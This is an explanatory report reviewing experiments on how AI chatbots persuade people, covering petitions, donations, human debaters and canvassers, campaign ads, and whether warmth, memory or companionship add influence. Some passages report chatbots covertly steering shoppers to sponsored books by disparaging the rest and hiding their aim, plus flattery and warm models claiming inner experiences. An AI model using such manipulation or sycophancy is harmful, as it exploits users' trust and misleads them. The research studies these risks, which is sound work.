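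In the first study, the chatbot raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the second, which tested newer models and different strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. Support for the petition in the second study rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 56th percentile.

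The chatbot had less effect on other actions. Participants in the first study could give part of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and the chatbot raised the average gift by 8 pence. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

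### Why opinions may not predict actions

Hackenburg and colleagues found little correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions when they compared chatbot set-ups with one another. In the first study, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it for each of 15 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

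These correlations compare set-ups rather than individuals, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship. With only eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and with 15 combinations the interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5.

The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence. In the first study, telling the model to use facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but the two had nearly the same effect on signing. In the second study, facts about the subject were among the most effective strategies for raising support but the least effective for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they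 would act raised signing by 21.2 points, leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Opinions changed more in set-ups where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of about 0.86 in both studies. Reported learning had no such relationship with signing petitions.

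The researchers suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Supporters can sign without changing their minds, and may need only a reminder, a plan or a little pressure. So the chatbot that changes the most opinions may not be the one that gets the most people to act. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, but it fits what campaigners have long known about getting sympathetic voters to the polls.

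Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of an AI system's influence. A companion that left its user's politics unchanged might still get them to donate, attend a protest or buy something they already half wanted. Some of the strategies, such as asking people to imagine how they would regret not acting, are closer to emotional pressure than a list of facts is. But all eight strategies increased signing, and their effects differed by only 7.5 points, so a chatbot did not need the most manipulative ones to get people to sign.

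### Debaters, canvassers and money for charity

A written message is a weak comparison for a chatbot because it is not interactive. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, released in June 2026, used human persuaders instead. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell them which. The project, including a later test with donations, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

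The best human persuaders in each group, except the randomly chosen online workers, could win prizes of up to £1,000. Before the main experiment, 1,154 online workers competed in a persuasion tournament, and roughly the top tenth advanced to the experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

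| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, and the researchers found no individual who was reliably more persuasive than the average AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

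The researchers then tried to help 43 of the debaters, who spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, practising against it, and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their average effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's message length and speed made a much larger difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less.

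The AI therefore seems to outperform these experts because it can deliver more information. A companion app that replies in short, chatty messages would lose much of that advantage, and would need some other source of influence to do better than a skilled human. It would still be a capable persuader, since the slowed-down AI was as effective as debating champions with about 16 hours of paid preparation.

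In the last experiment, eighteen canvassers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

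The estimate that AI was over three times as effective is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain (11.3 to 18.1). The canvassers also had to work by text, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written messages. Canvassers might do better on a doorstep, where people can see and hear them. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly donation.

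In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3), typically about ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision made about four and a half months after the first.

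### Paid participants, assigned topics and strangers

All these experiments used paid participants. Many talked for longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to spend the time on a survey. AISI says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy discussions outside an experiment.

Paid participants may also report the opinions they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this cannot explain effects that last for months, because people are unlikely to keep up a pretence for that long. The petition experiments also ease this concern somewhat, because people who signed had to give their name and email address to a real organisation. Still, some of the change that people report minutes after a conversation could be politeness, and that part would disappear first.

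The researchers also chose the topic, whereas in ordinary use a system with a political aim would have to find a way to bring it up. This difference seems to matter a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation on an assigned issue moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, while two months of hidden persuasion in everyday use did very little. The 0.36 SD shift is three times the shift from X's algorithm, but it comes from a deliberate attempt to persuade.

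No one in these experiments had a relationship with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI that persuades better than a stranger might therefore not persuade better than a friend. A chatbot that had become something like a friend might also be more persuasive, or its user might resent being lobbied by a companion they had turned to for comfort.

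## Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements and product search

Campaigns and shops already pay to influence people, mostly through advertisements and sponsored search results. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as these channels offers them little new, unless it is cheaper or reaches more people. Researchers have now tested chatbots against both channels.

### What campaign advertisements achieve

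Professional campaign advertisements have very small effects on voters, even in surveys that require people to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In most weeks from March to November, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch recent campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Across 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people, ratings of the targeted candidate moved by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

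Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The largest favourable effect in any week was 0.43 points, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight figures in the paper without changing its conclusions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements outside surveys, where they appeared more than 1.1 million times, and also found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

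According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot produced a 3.9-point shift towards Kamala Harris in 2024, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The 1.51-point shift towards Trump is much closer to the effect of the average advertisement. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, warn against comparing results across studies, because the participants and settings differ. A fair comparison has to test both the advertisement and the chatbot on the same kind of people in the same survey.

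### The cost of reaching a voter

The first such tests found no advantage for chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes two survey experiments in the United States, each with just over 5,000 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he wanted undocumented immigrants to pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

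The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three issues: immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot increased the share of people who agreed by almost exactly the same amount. The advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale, by 0.059 points.

Surveys skip a step that campaigns have to pay for, which is getting people to watch or talk at all. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated what it would cost to change one person's mind:

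cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

For advertisements, the researchers used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view, which they got from campaign professionals. They started from the 5-point effect that lasted five weeks, then reduced it because people pay less attention to an advertisement on YouTube than to one in a paid survey. Twelve experts' estimates of how much of a survey effect would remain in real life ranged from 1% to 60%, and the researchers used the lowest. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000, so each persuaded voter costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

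To estimate the cost of a conversation, the researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39. With a 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded voter ranges from $2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48 to $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74.

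The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its survey value and left the chatbot's at 100%. If the advertisement kept 2% of its effect, it would cost $50 to persuade a voter, about the same as with the cheapest chatbot. At the median expert's guess of 14%, it would cost about $7. Some difference is reasonable, since someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot is paying attention. But the researchers noticed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Facebook and Instagram, so the chatbot's effect probably needs some discount too.

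Reach is the larger obstacle for chatbots. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot two or more messages. If 5% of those 73 changed their minds, the offer would persuade about 0.04% of the people who saw it, compared with an assumed 0.05% for the video advertisement. In this calculation, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as a video, but the offer persuades no larger a share of the people who see it because fewer than one in 100 of them have a conversation.

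Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, which limits it to about 5,500 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The $1 offer could in theory persuade 57,000, but half of all American adults would have to see it. All these totals count people who changed their minds about a policy, which may not change how they vote.

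Companion apps would not face this recruitment problem in the same form, because their users already come back by choice. Chen and colleagues' calculation covers a single conversation. They expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users develop trust in them and one-sided bonds with them, but say that long-term use would also cost more.

### Newer models against an advertisement

Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments, with a total of 19,145 participants recruited through Prolific. Only the first experiment, in August 2025, included an advertisement. This 43-second video in favour of the same college-fees policy raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a control group that had watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points.

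The researchers had also planned to test a 30-second advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page. They instead used a result from the 2025 study, where the advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, which is 3.9 points more than the unadjusted figure and 7.7 more than the adjusted one. The immigration result is much more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk to a chatbot.

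The models differed less from one another than from the advertisement. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 moved opinion by 22.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. On the minimum wage, Claude again moved opinion the most, by 15.9 points, and GPT-4.1 moved it the least, by 11.7.

In the second experiment, held in November 2025, each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8, although the margins of error overlap. This experiment did not include an advertisement, so the claim that these later models are more persuasive than advertisements relies on the earlier comparison.

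Better models may be only part of the reason for the change since 2025. The earlier chatbots had detailed instructions modelled on doorstep canvassing, including to write simply and build rapport, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The chatbots in the August 2025 experiment typically wrote 614 words, and half had no instructions on how to persuade. People also spent longer with the chatbots than with the 43-second video advertisement, since a conversation could last over eight minutes. A longer video might have narrowed the gap, although the teacher's three-minute video in the earlier study had about the same effect as this advertisement.

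These results also complicate the finding from Britain that facts make chatbots persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le gave half of their chatbots the instruction that had worked best in Britain, which was to use information, and it made no overall difference. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect was 20.3 points with the instruction and 17.4 without it, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without it.

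The researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged the participant to do something, such as call a state representative. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the participant has already started to agree. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with the shift.

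If the newer models' lasting effect were also 50% larger, at 7.5 points instead of 5, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. But Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the larger effect lasts. Reach would also remain a problem, because a more persuasive model wouldn't make people more willing to accept an invitation to talk about politics.

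### Choosing a book with a search page or a chatbot

Shopping avoids part of this difficulty, because customers come looking for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

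One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without labelling them. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. In one of these groups, the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was instructed to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of those three groups had no other changes, another saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in the last the chatbot was also told to hide the steering.

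| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. All five models had similar effects.

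The last column gives participants' average score for identifying the promoted books. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no steering. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its aim. People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

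The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and label, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also tested the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. More than half of the people who received a clear warning still chose a sponsored book.

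The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the others sound worse. When free to choose how to persuade, they were 55 percentage points more likely to attach warnings or lukewarm remarks to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and were 65 percentage points more likely to tell the reader how well it suited them. The warnings were the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. Because books were sponsored at random, the difference in treatment could not reflect their quality. Treating the books this way comes close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, even though the chatbots rarely made provably false claims.

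Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots produced real conviction. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots, and by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. Most participants who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

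Most people gave up the book for a dollar, which suggests they did not care very much which one they got. It may be far easier for a chatbot to steer a choice between unfamiliar novels than a decision about a car or a pension. The effect on book choice is much larger than any of the political effects, perhaps because people rarely have an opinion about the books beforehand.

The experiment also can't show that conversation itself was responsible. Unlike the search page, the persuasive chatbot both talked with the customer and wrote glowing descriptions of some books and dull ones of others. A search page with the same slanted descriptions might have had much of the same effect. The British comparison of conversations with written arguments suggests that text alone can produce a good deal of the persuasive effect.

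Studies of political learning also suggest that the chat format matters little by itself. In a British trial by the AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much knowledge as people who used a search engine, even when the chatbot had instructions to be more persuasive (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google Search when Americans looked into crime rates or vaccine safety. But a chatbot could teach people true facts and still move their opinions, for example by choosing which facts to mention.

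### The missing experiment: a companion against a feed

No published experiment compares the persuasive effects of a companion chatbot and a social media feed. The feed experiments had no chatbots, and participants in the chatbot studies above talked only once with a chatbot they had no prior relationship with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks. But it measured their social health and relationships, and included neither a feed nor an attempt to persuade.

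To settle the matter, an experiment would need at least three products: a companion with warmth and memory, a plain chatbot running on the same model without them, and a social media feed. Each would have one version that argued for a position and one that did not, making six groups. The neutral versions are needed because weeks of using any of these products might change people's opinions or mood even without an argument. Comparing the companion with the plain chatbot would show how much warmth and memory add to persuasion, and comparing the companion with the feed would show which is more persuasive.

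All three products should draw on the same set of facts and arguments, so that the companion is not more persuasive simply because it says more. Researchers could add persuasive posts to people's real feeds with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile ones. The trial should last at least two months. The Replika study cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, and opinions need time to fade or build up after that. Researchers should ask participants for their opinions, count signatures on a real petition, and contact everyone again some months later.

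The trial would need two versions, because one number can't capture both how strong a message is and how often people meet it. In the first, everyone would receive the same number of persuasive messages each week. In the second, people would use the product as they liked, and the system would raise the subject only when it fitted. The companion might come out ahead in the first version but behind in the second, since *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that everyday conversations offer few natural openings for politics. The same study shows that such a trial is practical, because its researchers built their own chatbot and controlled its behaviour for eight weeks.

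The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Each comparison here is between two effects, and each effect is itself the difference between a persuasive and a neutral group. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

With *d* = 0.1, slightly less than the effect of switching on X's algorithm, this gives about 3,100 people per group. Asking for opinions before the trial as well as after would reduce that to about 1,600 per group, or 9,600 in all, if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7. Stray and colleagues' trial of re-ranked feeds had almost that many participants, but fewer than half answered the final survey, so researchers running the new trial might have to recruit around 20,000 people for each form of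 it. They would also need to record who already used a companion, because people who accept one from a research team may respond differently from people who went looking for one.

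## Whether a relationship makes AI more persuasive

The argument that companion chatbots are more persuasive assumes that a warm and attentive chatbot makes its user feel attached, that the attached user comes to trust it, and that the user then adopts its opinions or acts on its advice. If any of these steps doesn't hold, the argument fails. Researchers have tested several of the steps, mostly in separate experiments.

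### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested the first step in two trials between April and June 2025. In the larger trial, the 2,028 UK adults from their survey signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller one, 1,506 people had one session and answered a second survey about a month later.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's friendliness by altering its internal computations, rather than by writing instructions into its system prompt, as operators usually do. Their model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, turns text into long lists of numbers, which dozens of layers transform before the model produces its next word. The researchers compiled about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a distant reply to the same message. They used these to train a steering vector, which is another list of numbers.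 Adding it to the model's numbers at one layer makes warm, self-disclosing replies more likely, and subtracting it makes the replies cold and formal.

The researchers could add or subtract the whole vector or half of it, or leave the model unchanged, which gave them five settings from −1 to +1. The typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale. Steering is also harder for users to override than instructions are. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to talk like a close friend. Models given their personality through instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

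Participants were also randomly assigned a topic: half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated British policy. Separately, half were randomly assigned a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the rest had one that started afresh every day.

The main results compare people on the two warm settings with people on the two cold ones. The cold settings made the chatbot deliberately unfriendly, so the effects are probably larger than they would be between a companion and an ordinary assistant.

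### More attachment, less enjoyment

Each week, participants rated their attachment on scales from 0 to 100. Those with warm models scored 6.04 points higher on separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over), 10.34 higher on feeling understood, 2.71 higher on reliance and 2.47 higher on self-disclosure. The last two effects were only just statistically significant. Self-disclosure averaged 68 across all the models, so people seem fairly willing to confide even in a cold chatbot.

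Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to half strength and was lower at full strength. Participants' ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was followed the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A company that wanted attached users would therefore have a reason to avoid extreme warmth.

The appeal of warmth also faded. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had tired slightly of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones a little more. They never found the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

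Separation distress, a sign of attachment, instead rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the warm ones, although most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. Meanwhile, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. People with warm models ended the month 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

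Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. About 23% of individual participants showed it, becoming sadder about stopping while enjoying the chatbot less. The researchers would expect one more such case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model than among people who discussed policy with a cold one. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so very slight changes count.

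A companion's influence should weaken within weeks if people listen to it because they enjoy talking to it, but it could last much longer if they listen because they are attached to it and don't want to lose it.

Discussing emotional matters rather than policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the model's warmth. The gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of it may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They combined a question about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions with one about using its information or acting on its advice. Someone who has spent the week discussing their job or marriage has more advice to act on than someone who has been debating policy.

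### A change of belief about AI itself

Four weeks with a warm model also changed what people thought about AI in general. They rated AI assistants as seeming 11.0 points more conscious than people with cold models did. Their belief that AI really is conscious and can have feelings was 4.9 points higher, although most participants still thought it was not. They also moved 14.5 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend, though on average they still saw it as closer to a tool.

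These beliefs changed even though the assigned topics had nothing to do with consciousness. The warm models simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, so participants repeatedly saw apparent signs of an inner life. A companion may be especially good at changing such beliefs because its own behaviour serves as the evidence.

A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is really conscious (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing this belief takes repeated conversations. But they questioned the single-conversation group a month later and the four-week group at the end of its last session, so a short-lived effect of one conversation could have faded by then.

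### The missing results on opinions

In the policy debates, participants chose from 25 topics taken from opinion polls, and the model argued in favour of the proposal. Participants rated their support for the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each debate. These ratings could have shown directly whether warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the paper does not report them, so it provides no evidence on whether anyone's political opinions changed.

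It also leaves out three weekly tasks that tested influence more openly, in which participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they were willing to continue with the study. Kirk and colleagues say a separate paper will cover the results. Gausen (2025) also treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work.

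The unreported data come close to testing whether a relationship makes AI more persuasive. For a month, about 1,000 people debated policy with the same underlying model at five levels of warmth. If the warm models changed opinions more, and their lead grew from week to week, a developing relationship would be a likely explanation.

The dial changes sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% between settings of −1.5 and +1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. A chatbot that readily agrees with its user may argue poorly for a view the user rejects. A warmer setting could then make people more receptive but weaken the argument, and the two effects might cancel out.

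### Greetings, praise and emojis

A smaller experiment kept the arguments the same and varied only how the chatbot presented them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults to consider a plan for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read that experts wanted to set aside money for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

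All the assistants used the same prepared arguments. Some were warm, greeting participants, praising their questions and using emojis. Some tailored their explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and said so. Others did both, or neither.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that a tailored explanation fits a friendly manner but clashes with a neutral one.

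The evidence that warmth backfires is weak. Both 7-point effects were smaller than the sample could reliably detect, and neither remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. That adjustment may be too strict, because warmth and tailoring themselves changed both. With or without it, the experiment found no sign that warmth or tailoring helps.

Neither cue made a detectable difference to people's decisions. Across the versions of the assistant, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it, so most of the switching was in the direction the AI had argued for. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an AI, and some people might have changed their minds anyway. The decision also had no consequences for anyone.

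Yazan and colleagues also tested whether trust explained the results. Warmth and tailoring did not change how much people trusted the assistant. People who trusted its competence more tended to move further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust, roughly a feeling of comfort in relying on it, tended to move less. If real, that pattern would suggest that companions are less persuasive, since they presumably inspire more emotional trust than trust in their competence. But the two kinds of trust were closely correlated, at about 0.77, and estimates of the separate effects of such similar measures are often unstable. The researchers also measured trust after the conversation, so people may have trusted the assistant because it had convinced them.

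A cheerful greeting does very little to create a relationship. The whole session typically took 12 minutes, and participants rated even the neutral assistants slightly above the midpoint of the warmth scale. The result therefore applies better to an assistant with a friendly tone than to a companion someone has talked to for months.

### An icebreaker with a third party

Small talk before an argument is another simple way to build a bond. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested it with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. A chatbot encouraged participants to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined the conversation and played another person who needed persuading.

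In two groups, Yuu doubted the advice at first but accepted it halfway through. One of these groups began with a short, friendly chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning, and their attitudes changed by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than those of the group that had no chat. A third group also had the friendly chat, but Yuu never accepted the advice, and this group's attitudes changed the least.

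The icebreaker did not clearly improve on ordinary persuasion. People who had the friendly chat and then saw Yuu give in changed by about 0.27 points more than people who talked to the persuading chatbot alone, but the difference was not significant. Without the chat, adding Yuu seems to have made persuasion slightly less effective, if it had any effect. So the icebreaker may only have offset the distraction of an unfamiliar third party who began by raising doubts.

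The friendly chat was also with Yuu, not with the chatbot doing the persuading, so the experiment tested peer pressure from a friend. It does not show that people are more easily persuaded by a chatbot they already know. A companion could apply such peer pressure by appearing to be persuaded by an advertisement or political message that it and the user had seen together.

### Memory and repeated conversations

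*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of spending time with a chatbot from the effect of being known by it. The Google DeepMind researchers analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot was given no information about them. For another, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long survey about their life and personality.

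People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day. They also came to find it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had little effect on these changes. People noticed it, but it did not make them feel any closer to the chatbot.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the other group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon feels intrusive. That cannot fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day. It had only been told to personalise its replies, and those instructions may have changed its advice in some other way. The group with survey profiles largely caught up over the following days.

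On the last day, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from the chatbot. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered some impossible ideas. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. People whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible ideas, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

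The effect of repetition is less certain than it looks, because every group talked to the chatbot daily and there was no comparison group without repeated conversations. People may simply have got better at using the chatbot, or found the later topics more rewarding. The analysis also leaves out the roughly 10% who dropped out after the first session, some of whom may have disliked the experience.

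The growing closeness seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood each week. Timing could explain the difference. Akbulut and colleagues followed people for five days, while Kirk and colleagues first measured attachment at the end of the first week. If closeness rises for several days and then slowly declines, both findings could be correct.

The two studies agree about memory. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, although it moved them about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them. But those with warm models and no memory rated their chatbot 13 points higher for remembering them than those with cold models did. A warm manner can apparently give people some of the impression that a chatbot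 knows them.

These results fit the small benefit of using personal details in political arguments. But the chatbots in both trials used personal details to make their replies helpful or engaging. Nobody told them to look for a user's weak points, which is the use of memory that worries critics such as Rosenberg.

### How often people follow personal advice

People say they readily follow AI advice, even without a relationship with the AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

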